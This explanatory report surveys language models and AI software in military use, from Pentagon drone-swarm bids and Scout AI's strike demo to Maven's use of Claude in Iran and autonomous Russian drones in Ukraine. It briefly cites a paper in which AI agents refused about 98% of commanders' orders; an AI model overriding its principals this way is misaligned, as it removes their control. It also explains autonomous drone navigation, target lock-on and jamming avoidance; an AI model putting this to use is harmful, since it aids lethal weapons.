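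SpaceX and xAI, which had just merged, won a place with a joint proposal and were reportedly working on the whole project. Their involvement doesn't show that Grok would choose targets, since SpaceX could write conventional software for that part.

Anthropic submitted its bid during its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. It proposed using Claude to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, but not for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. It also wanted to research with the Pentagon how to develop and evaluate autonomous weapons safely. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg could not find out why.

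The bid seems to conflict with Anthropic's refusal to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons. One person familiar with the bid said the company saw no conflict, because a human could monitor the swarm and stop it if necessary. But a swarm that a human can stop could still count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Stopping the swarm also depends on the radio link, which is expected to fail at times, according to the contest guidance.

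Google won a place in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but later withdrew. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the company told the government on 11 February that it was leaving, a few weeks after submitting its proposal. Records that Bloomberg reviewed show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The contest continued without Google, whose withdrawal is the clearest case in the contest of a developer declining a drone project it could have had.

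### Scout AI's demonstration

On 18 February 2026 Scout AI, a Californian start-up founded in 2024, released a video in which software called Fury directed a ground vehicle and several drones that found and blew up a truck. The details below come from the company's press release (Scout AI, 2026) and TechSpot's retelling of a WIRED report.

1. A commander typed or spoke an objective into the company's command software.
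2. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) wrote a mission plan, and the commander approved it.
3. The large model gave tasks to smaller models of about 10 billion parameters, which ran on the ground vehicle and the drones.
4. The smaller models sent commands to the software that already steered each vehicle. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones.
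5. One drone identified the truck, and Fury redirected the other vehicles.
6. A drone received what TechSpot calls "computational clearance" and detonated its explosive charge on impact.
7. Fury wrote an assessment of the damage.

The models differ in size because they run on different hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes and needs a server. One with 10 billion takes up 20 gigabytes, or about 5 if engineers compress it heavily, and can fit on a powerful onboard computer. Even the smaller models are probably far larger than the vision models on Ukrainian attack drones.

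New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes Fury as a family of vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and output movements. According to Scout AI, the orchestrator reads a vehicle's technical documentation and writes instructions in JSON, a common text format for structured data, without changing the flight-control code that keeps the vehicle stable. Ramos Silva and Burke divided the work the same way. Fury goes further than their laboratory system because some of its models run on the vehicles themselves and the mission ended in a real explosion.

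It is unclear which general-purpose model Fury started from, or whether it started from a single one. Colby Adcock, the chief executive, told WIRED that the company retrains foundation models from hyperscalers, the operators of the largest data centres, until they become "a warfighter". OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock's Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war*, drawing on a TechCrunch visit, also reports that the work builds on existing language models. New Atlas calls the software proprietary, which is compatible with the other accounts because a company can retrain someone else's model and sell the result under its own name. Scout AI needs a model's files to run it on a vehicle, so it must have used an open-weight model, trained its own or made a special agreement with a developer. The demonstration supports the claim that "the same technology" commands armed drones, but it is not evidence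 that Claude, Gemini, GPT or Grok does.

Accounts of the human role also differ. Scout AI said in its press release that the system kept "a human operator in the loop for supervision", though a person who supervises a system is usually described as "on the loop". TechSpot reported that the system carried out the attack "without real-time human intervention". By April the company was advertising "a fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission executed by AI agents", as quoted in Intelligence Community News' *Scout AI raises $100M Series A funding*.

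Both accounts can be true of the same mission, because the commander approved a plan at the start and the software handled everything after that. Whether the drone acted as an autonomous weapon depends on whether the commander approved an attack on that particular truck or on any truck in the area, which neither account makes clear.

Scout AI expected its system to need at least another year of development before deployment. It planned to start with logistics and move on to autonomous weapons soon afterwards, according to OODA Loop.

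### Voice control without a language model

Anduril, a much larger defence company, gave a similar demonstration at an airstrip in Texas in 2024. One technician used a laptop and voice commands to control four drones as they took off, formed up and patrolled. When a simulated enemy aircraft approached, one drone broke away and fired a simulated missile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek*. Axios' *In remote Texas, Anduril probes future of drone warfare* (2024) reported that the drones were jet-powered and needed the operator's permission at some points.

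The show is weak evidence about language models. An Anduril executive told Breaking Defense (2024) that the company was still exploring them for drone operations and had tried them only in simulations. The executive's example was closer to office work than to flying, with an operator asking a drone for a summary after a long patrol.

Another company, Primordial Labs, has built voice control for small quadcopters without a large language model, so a video of a soldier talking to a drone doesn't show what kind of software processes the commands. Army Times' *Voice-controlled drones a military game-changer, Primordial Labs says* reports that all of the company's software runs locally.

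### DeepSeek and other models in Chinese military records

Some Chinese records name a language model in connection with vehicles and drone swarms. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 km/h. A Reuters investigation, carried by The Jerusalem Post, described the vehicle as "powered by" DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose language models anyone can download.

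The phrase doesn't make clear what DeepSeek does. A language model would be too slow to steer at 50 km/h, so DeepSeek probably interprets orders or plans routes while faster software steers.

Reuters also found a patent filing from Beihang University, known for military aviation research, that describes using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions when it targets other drones and light aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. That is more than 200 scenarios a second, so conventional simulation software probably did most of the calculation. Reuters could not verify the result or establish that all the products in the records existed, and a patent can describe a machine that nobody has built.

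Procurement notices are better evidence of what the Chinese military wants to buy. In 2025 Reuters saw a dozen that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises more notices from a US congressional report of November 2026. In January 2026, the military sought servers for a command information system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it asked for comments on a project to develop software and agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax. In July it specified DeepSeek for a training range where staff would practise "intelligent attack" on computer systems. Other notices concerned office networks and medical records.

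None of the notices that IANS describes is for a drone. They suggest that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), like the American military, wants language models mostly for command staff, programmers and offices. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. In January John Moolenaar, who chairs one of the committees, said documents showed that Nvidia had given technical support for a DeepSeek model "utilized within PLA systems", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). His statement is stronger than a purchase notice supports, but it leaves unclear what those systems do.

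American models have also contributed indirectly, through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Chinese military researchers have distilled models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carried a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. An intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, for instance, had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run inside military networks.

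The review also covers two drone projects in which researchers shrank models for image processing and target recognition. One model was meant to let a drone analyse live video and support targeting decisions after losing communications. The Reuters report does not connect either model to OpenAI or Anthropic, so these projects are not evidence that Chinese targeting software was derived from GPT or Claude.

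### Why open weights remove the need for consent

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a model's weights as "the learned parameters determining how models process information". Once a developer publishes them, an army can copy the files to an isolated network and run the model there. The Chinese project of May 2026 required all four of its model families to work without internet access. The developer of a model run this way has no account it can close or logs it can read. It can prohibit military use in its licence, but to enforce that it would have to discover the violation and find a court that could stop an army. The army can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests.

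Anthropic has to agree before Claude goes onto the Pentagon's systems, but has little control over it after that. A company that publishes a model's weights makes that decision only once for all users, often before it knows who they will be.

Some developers may be willing to supply armies. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and the company did not respond to Reuters's questions. But an army doesn't need a developer's permission to use a model with open weights. When a developer refuses to take part, as Google did in the Orchestrator contest, an army loses only the difference in quality between that company's model and the best one it can download.

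Buyers may not know which model they have either. The chairmen of the two House committees want a standard that would let a buyer identify the underlying model when a supplier sells it under another name. If the standard covered American defence start-ups, it could establish which model Fury was built on.

### Whether "translation only" can hold

A developer that keeps its weights private can still set conditions on how its model is used. In the Orchestrator contest, the condition was that OpenAI's technology would only translate commands. According to The Decoder, several defence officials in the Pentagon told Bloomberg they want the same limit, with generative AI translating commands and not controlling how drones behave.

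The limit is clear when an order is complete. "Craft 3, climb to 80 metres" has one correct translation, which simple code can check. But plain language is useful to commanders largely because it lets them leave things out. Krishnan and Ting, writing about drone interfaces in 2026, describe language models as turning "ambiguous natural language intent into structured plans or code". To turn an ambiguous order into a plan, a model has to decide how to resolve the ambiguity.

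The Line Bravo order shows how easily such a decision can involve force. Under the order, the vehicles wait unless a threat crosses the line, but it doesn't specify what they should do if one does. They could report it, retreat or attack. If they carry explosives and the model writes "attack" into the plan, the model has decided to use force, even though it was only translating the order.

The model could prompt the commander to clarify the order, which is clearly the best option while the radio link works. But jamming is expected under the contest guidance, and Breaking Defense describes one of the hardest parts of the project as adapting a plan without stopping to ask for new instructions. A strict translator needs more instructions, which is the opposite of what the Pentagon wants from the software.

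A model can also influence an attack without any access to weapons or targeting software. Suppose a commander orders a swarm to stop the trucks at the bridge, but the area has two bridges. The language model sends the drones to the northern one, where separate targeting software finds trucks and attacks them, as designed. The language model's choice of bridge determined which trucks the drones destroyed, even though the model stayed within every limit that Bloomberg's sources described.

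Defense One (2026) quotes researchers who see misinterpreted instructions as a new kind of failure. "A waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction," they write, but an agent can, and they argue that current rules provide no way to detect or measure this. The outlet also cites a paper in which agents built on the best-known language models rejected about 98% of military commanders' orders. That figure probably depends heavily on the orders and the models, but an agent that refuses even one order is doing more than translating, because a translator is supposed to pass on every order.

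Engineers can make the limit firmer by leaving any command that releases a weapon out of the harness. They can also add a default to the harness, so that when an order doesn't cover an event, the vehicles report it and keep waiting. That default would make the Line Bravo order safe, but the vehicles would react more slowly. A commander can also check the plan on a map before the vehicles move, and would probably notice the wrong bridge.

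This kind of approval covers only the plan the commander saw. Fury adjusts its plan as the situation changes, and Scout AI's press release does not mention a second approval.

The limit also depends on OpenAI's partner, which builds the complete system around OpenAI's component and decides what information reaches the model. Bloomberg's sources described OpenAI's role in February, when the contest's first phase involved only software. In the later phases, vehicles have to share information about targets, and the easiest way to let a language model revise a plan is to give it that information. A "translation only" rule can reliably limit which commands a model may issue, but not how much its interpretation of an order affects who is attacked.

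### What staged demonstrations leave unproved

Scout AI's video shows one success, but not how many attempts came before it. The company says nobody scripted the mission or controlled the vehicles manually, but a script could produce the same scene if whoever wrote it knew where the truck was. In a harder test, the truck would move after the mission began, or the drones would have to leave alone a similar truck parked beside it. Scout AI also says its software can work with poor communications, but it doesn't mention any jamming in its account of the test.

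Scout AI probably has records that could answer some of these questions. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* reports that Scout AI's engineers review field tests with a tool that synchronises their spoken notes with video and vehicle data. If the company published such logs, they could show when a person stepped in and how long the models took to respond.

The military's own videos have similar gaps. In January 2026 the Pentagon released less than a minute and a half of footage from an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which a lead drone directed three others against simulated tanks. The narrator said the leader would "identify what needs to be hit", but Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human had designated the targets. The outlet's description does not establish whether the drones used a language model.

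Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the United States needs experiments like Scout AI's to stay competitive. But he doubts that anyone can easily verify that the models are reliable, given that civilian versions sometimes fail at online shopping. The Orchestrator contest could provide better evidence than any company's video, because competitors must pass successive stages in front of military operators. To provide that evidence, the Pentagon would have to publish how often each system misinterpreted an order as well as who won.

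## Reports of language models used in military operations

According to reports from actual operations, headquarters staff have used language models to help them read, search and plan. Journalists have described such use by Israel after October 2023, and by the United States in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Much less is public about what the software did in these operations than in staged demonstrations. Most of the people who described its role spoke anonymously, and few officials have named a model.

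### Translation and search in Israeli intelligence work

The Associated Press (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose steeply after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Its evidence was firmer than that of most later reports, because its journalists reviewed Microsoft data on the military's usage as well as interviewing people.

Much of that use was transcription and translation. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, could find people giving each other directions, or a conversation between two people in a 50-page document. Analysts could then check such passages against the military's own AI systems to pinpoint a location.

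In this arrangement, the commercial software supplied evidence and Israel's own systems did the targeting, but an error in the evidence can carry over into the targeting. Translation models generally work best in English, and a mistranslated street name could lead a targeting system to the wrong building.

The data do not show which OpenAI models Israel used. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, according to Common Dreams. That is consistent with Israel's use of the models, because Azure customers can use them without dealing with OpenAI.

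### How Maven turns sensor data into possible targets

The American reports are mostly about the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account, though it relies partly on Palantir's documents and demonstrations.

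| Step | What Maven does | What a language model can add |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combines feeds from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents | Answers questions about documents in plain language |
| Detect | Vision models put a yellow box around possible targets, and people check the labels | Looks for patterns across thousands of detections |
| Choose a target | Shows detections on one map, with friendly forces and civilians | Helps an analyst interpret what the enemy intends |
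| Match a weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Proposes courses of action |
| Strike and assess | Passes on the user's order and shows the result | Recommends next steps from new drone detections |

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to Maven by 2024. Much of the benefit comes from having the data in one place. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

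In a planned campaign, many targets come from a database of thousands of sites that analysts compile over years, rather than from live sensors. Analysts also compile "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), specialists then match sites with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders for individual units. Maven can speed up these stages, but any wrong entry in the database will then also move through them faster.

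Maven worked without Claude for years. The most widely quoted measure of how much AI helps with targeting comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the output of a targeting team that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Palantir did not announce that it would bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024, so the reduction in staff cannot be due to Claude.

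### What Claude adds

Palantir connects language models to Maven through a separate layer of software. One tool lets users ask questions about documents they upload. Another, Maven Agent Studio, provides assistants with their own information and tools. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models could also take in thousands of detections from vision models and find patterns over time. For example, an analyst might ask which of last month's truck sightings look like deliveries to the same depot.

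An anonymous official at the same agency said language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from vision models. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that at least some users consider Claude more than a convenience.

Sources disagree on whether Claude itself suggests targets. The strongest claim is from the Washington Post, which reported that "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", with coordinates and an order of priority (quoted on a personal blog by Reece, 2026). Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not directly recommend targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising relevant documents.

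"Powered by" can mean that Claude chose the targets or only that Claude is one component of the program that did. A week later, the Washington Post used more cautious wording in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), writing that Maven suggests the targets and is "powered in part" by Claude. Even if Claude only summarises the intelligence on 50 sites, it influences the order of the target list when an officer or a ranking algorithm relies on the summaries. Maven's logs could show which component produced each suggestion, but none are public.

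### The raid on Caracas

US forces captured Maduro and his wife on 3 January 2026, in an operation that included bombing several sites in Caracas. In February, the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The article did not specify what Claude did. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation, the Defense Department declined to comment, and Palantir did not immediately respond. CSIS notes that the Palantir system is also unspecified, so it may not have been Maven.

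The article mentions that AI tools can do everything from summarising documents to "controlling autonomous drones". This refers to AI tools in general, not to their use in the raid. No source reports that Claude controlled a drone in Caracas.

The dispute that followed gives some support to the report that Claude was involved. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* reports that an Anthropic employee allegedly asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used Claude in the raid. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that the Pentagon said an Anthropic executive had raised concerns, which Anthropic denied. The accounts may differ because a question can easily sound like an objection when a third party repeats it, but in both, someone at Anthropic had to ask a supplier what the company's own model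 had done.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command still used Claude in the attack. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Journal's list of tasks: "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

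The most serious item on the list is "target identification", which could mean that Claude matched a commander's name to an address, found a mention of a missile depot in intercepted messages, or recommended attacking a known site. The retellings also differ on when this happened. Olson's version ties the list to the strikes themselves, while The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic's Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026) uses the same list to describe how headquarters around the world, including Central Command, use Claude in general. Central Command declined to comment on specific systems.

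An on-the-record statement supports two of the three tasks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote two days before the attack that defence and intelligence agencies used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. The sources for the third task, target identification, are anonymous. People who spoke to the New York Times, as quoted by Futurism, said that Claude works with Maven to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers, which is a milder phrase because someone still has to decide whether a point of interest is a target.

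The Post's sources gave the most detail about scale. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which carried the Post's report, cites three people who said Maven was supplying targets and priorities in real time. Two of them said most parts of the military used Claude with Maven every day. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed without naming a model that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

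American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven. After three weeks the pace was 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). These numbers are weak evidence of Claude's contribution, because they also depend on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how much planning was done beforehand. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war.

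The numbers are also a poor measure of success. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Maven can suggest targets, but it doesn't assess whether striking them will help end the war.

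### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports the best-documented death toll, which comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians. Airwars estimates that between 157 and 168 people died. It identified 157 of them: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults.

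Iranian state media settled on 168 dead, although the Post attributed a figure of at least 175 to them. Al-Monitor reported an Iranian claim that 168 children died, but that number is probably the total death toll, including adults. Articles about AI often give a figure of 120 children, which is close to the Airwars count.

The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November. Lawmakers said an officer from outside Central Command had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the investigation until after the November elections.

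Public knowledge of the findings comes from leaks. In March the New York Times reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, and that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but satellite images show a wall between the two by 2016. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. The people who developed the targets never learned of this. A Los Angeles Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, also describes an analyst's note that was missed and computer systems that did not share information.

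No public source establishes that Claude, or any other language model, selected the school. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human analysts. They thought the base had probably been on a target list that the military had built over decades. A former senior defence official told the Post much the same and warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. But the military had added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the war, and another of the Post's sources did not know whether the school was among them.

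A role for AI has not been ruled out either. The New York Times reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing software had contributed, although officials said the strike was a human error either way. O'Connor lists "an over-reliance on AI" among the causes given in press reports, but does not identify the software or say what people trusted it to do.

Defense One argues more broadly that Maven let planners produce targets faster than they could check them. If so, AI could have contributed to the deaths even if no model processed any text about the school. This is plausible, and three people told the Post that older targets may not have received a fresh review because the campaign moved so fast. But the argument is still an inference from the outcome, and nobody has shown that a reviewer ran out of time on this target.

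Outdated records could also explain the strike without any role for AI. Hegseth had cut the office updating the Pentagon's no-strike lists, and Wes Bryant, who worked there, said it was well known that the list was out of date. An entry that calls a school a military building would mislead a person as well as a language model. Albergotti suggests that AI might even have prevented the strike, since comparing old and new satellite images, or just searching the internet, could have revealed the school.

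Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said that any such use of Claude would not have crossed Anthropic's limits, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", according to Amnesty International USA. Since he did not know what had happened, he was presumably relying on the American rule that people approve every target. That rule means a person authorised the strike, but it does not establish who or what supplied the information that person relied on.

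### ChatGPT, Grok and Claude on Maven

The reports about Claude cover only the opening of the war. Because the Pentagon moved Maven to other models months before September, later strikes on Iran may have involved ChatGPT or Grok.

Emil Michael's comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok is one of the few on-the-record statements that name the language models used on Maven. He favoured ChatGPT over Claude and rated Grok the fastest. Vincent reported that he also said each had "different attributes depending on the mission". In March he had described Claude as good at coding, and said xAI had advantages in real-time content and Google in robotics.

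He did not say which tasks the users had compared the models on. Speed matters most to a person waiting for an answer, so his remark about Grok's speed suggests that staff put questions to the models directly. The remark does not show how often each model misreads a report or invents a detail, which a commander would need to know before relying on it.

### How close the models come to the weapons

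None of these reports describes a language model steering a drone or releasing a weapon. Because many operations are secret, this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, though people willing to tell the Post that Maven suggested targets might well have mentioned it if they had known of it.

In Maven, however, a language model is closer to a weapon than the term "decision support" suggests. A user can select a target, pick an aircraft and order the strike in a single program, which also offers agents that can use tools. Whether such an agent could order a strike depends on which tools its harness provides, and this is unclear from CSIS's description. The Pentagon could clarify this by publishing the list of permitted tools, without revealing anything about any particular operation.

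### What developers can see

In February 2026, Axios's sources disagreed about how much Anthropic knew of the Pentagon's use of Claude. One doubted that Anthropic could see enough to be comfortable with every use. Another said that the company could see how Claude was being used and was confident that the military followed Anthropic's policies.

In court filings described by AI News (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that it could neither see nor control a deployed model. The company had a reason to stress this, since the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage operations. But the judge in California accepted the account, and it is consistent with Amodei's ignorance about Minab.

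The confidence that Axios's source described probably came from what partners and officials told Anthropic. After the Caracas raid, Anthropic's spokesman said the company worked "closely with our partners to ensure compliance". Even in its lawsuit, Anthropic cited press reports for the claim that the military had used Anthropic's tools to attack Iran.

Microsoft could see somewhat more of the Israeli military's AI use on its commercial cloud. Its data showed how heavily the military used each kind of tool but did not identify the OpenAI models. Usage figures also cannot show whether an analyst was translating a letter or looking for someone to attack.

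A developer in this position cannot learn from mistakes in the field unless the military reports them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. The military has done such a check for Minab but has not published it. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he publishes it.

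## Drones that selected targets in Ukraine and the software aboard them

Russian and Ukrainian drones have used AI in combat since about 2023, and in a few reported cases the software picked the target itself. This software runs on the drone and steers it into the target, unlike the language models that staff consulted during the Iran war. The best-documented case is a Russian strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The evidence points to a small vision model on a cheap computer, although nobody has published the software.

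### Why jamming moves decisions onto the drone

The pilot of a radio-controlled drone sends commands and receives video by radio, and a jammer that drowns out either signal ends the pilot's control. Jammers are cheap and let defenders disable drones without firing far more expensive interceptors, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected—so Ukraine shot it down* (2026) explains. The signals also help the enemy detect the drone, and pilots have become prime targets.

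At long range, the curve of the earth blocks a drone's radio link even without jamming. Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian flight instructor, told Komersant Ukrainian that operators often can't see a distant target because of jamming or the radio horizon, the point beyond which the ground blocks the signal. Over flat land, the distance to that point in kilometres is roughly 4.1 × (√a + √d), where a is the height of the operator's antenna and d the height of the drone, both in metres. With a 5-metre antenna and a target 40 km away, the drone has to stay above about 55 metres to keep the link, so the pilot loses the picture during the final dive, when aiming matters most.

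One remedy is a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone, which keeps the pilot in control and leaves no radio signal for jammers to block. The other is onboard software that lets the drone operate without the pilot.

### From take-off to impact

A drone that flies a whole attack without a link has to do four things.

1. **Navigate.** Before launch, the crew loads images of the terrain along the route. In flight, the software compares the camera picture with the stored images, finds a feature such as a river bend in both, and works out the drone's position. Between matches, the autopilot estimates the position from speed, heading and motion sensors, and the error grows until the next match. None of this requires satellite navigation, which jammers also block.
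2. **Detect objects.** Near the target, a vision model examines each camera image. It draws boxes around the objects it recognises and gives each one a label, such as "truck", and a score for how confident it is.
3. **Lock on.** The operator or the software selects one box. A tracking program then follows that object from image to image, even if the vision model misses it for a moment.
4. **Approach.** The software steers towards the box. If the camera covers 60 degrees with 640 pixels, an object 64 pixels to the right of centre is about 6.6 degrees to the right, so the autopilot turns that way. It repeats the correction many times a second until impact.

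The drone cannot lock on to a target until its model detects it. A 6-metre truck 1 km away is only about 10 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide full-HD image from such a camera, which leaves the model little detail to recognise it by.

A guided drone and an autonomous weapon can differ only in step 3, where the guided drone's operator taps a box on a screen and the autonomous weapon uses a line of code to select the box with the highest score.

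### When a person picks the target

In most AI-assisted attacks, a person chooses the target and the software steers the drone over the last stretch. Russia introduced this kind of machine vision with its Lancet-3 attack drones in mid to late 2023, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

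The benefit seems to be large. CSIS found that autonomous navigation, which includes this last stretch, raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine, and soldiers could learn the autonomous functions in a day or less. The figures draw on interviews with officers and with manufacturers, who had a product to sell. The definition of success is also fairly generous, because Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a reasonable radius, not on a particular part of a vehicle.

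Such drones were still rare at the end of 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built.

Software can do nearly all the work of intercepting a drone while a person still decides what to attack. Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* describes a system that Ukraine tested in combat near Kharkiv against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. The operator watches the targets, selects one and authorises the attack. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed, identifies it and homes in by itself.

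Ukrainian firms prefer small models trained on small datasets partly because they can change them quickly. If Russian troops adopt a new decoy or kind of camouflage, a firm can gather new images from its own drones' flights or from social media, retrain the model and send out an update. The military can also let firms train models on selected parts of the defence ministry's much larger collection, inside a protected system. Many firms save more time by starting from open-source vision software. But a narrow model recognises only the kinds of object in its training data, so one trained on trucks and artillery has no label for an ambulance and may classify it as a truck.

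### Groups that time their own attacks

Some Ukrainian units also let software decide when each drone attacks. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes small groups of drones running software from Swarmer, an American start-up. "You set the target and they do the rest," said one Ukrainian officer, whose unit had used the software more than 100 times.

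A typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator sets a zone to search, marks targets in the reconnaissance video and orders the strike. The software then decides when each bomber acts, based on its distance from the target, its remaining battery and its bombs. For example, it makes sense for a bomber that is close but low on battery to go first. The bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed.

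The article does not describe Swarmer's "AI engine" in detail, but this division of work does not require a language model. Ordinary code can compare distances and battery levels in far less than a second.

The operator decides what to attack, but has less control over how much force the drones use. Each bomber can carry up to 25 small bombs, so a single order could release as many as 50. The operator can abort a mission, but can transmit to the group only once a minute, so an order to stop may arrive too late.

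These groups are also much smaller than the word "swarm" suggests. Swarmer designed its software for up to 690 drones, but had tested it successfully with no more than 25 and was preparing a test with 100.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. One of them hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

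The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft with a declared range of up to 40 km. An operator normally flies it by radio, but according to Ukraine, Russia had been testing a version without a radio link in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days after the strike, Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian interceptors had shot one down for the first time.

Ukrainian drone experts, military commanders and a forensic team examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They reported four main findings:

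- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- Inside was a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that sells for a few hundred dollars.
- The computer held images of the terrain, which investigators could read because the Russians had not encrypted it.
- It also held code that revealed which kinds of object the drone would attack, including propane tanks.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Officials showed New York Times reporters debris from two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Readers have to rely on investigators from one side of the war for information about that drone.

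Because the drone had no antenna, a pilot could not have controlled it by radio. Meduza adds that it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted. A pilot could still have controlled it through a fibre-optic cable, and Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya that summer. But such a drone carries a spool of cable, and neither article mentions one.

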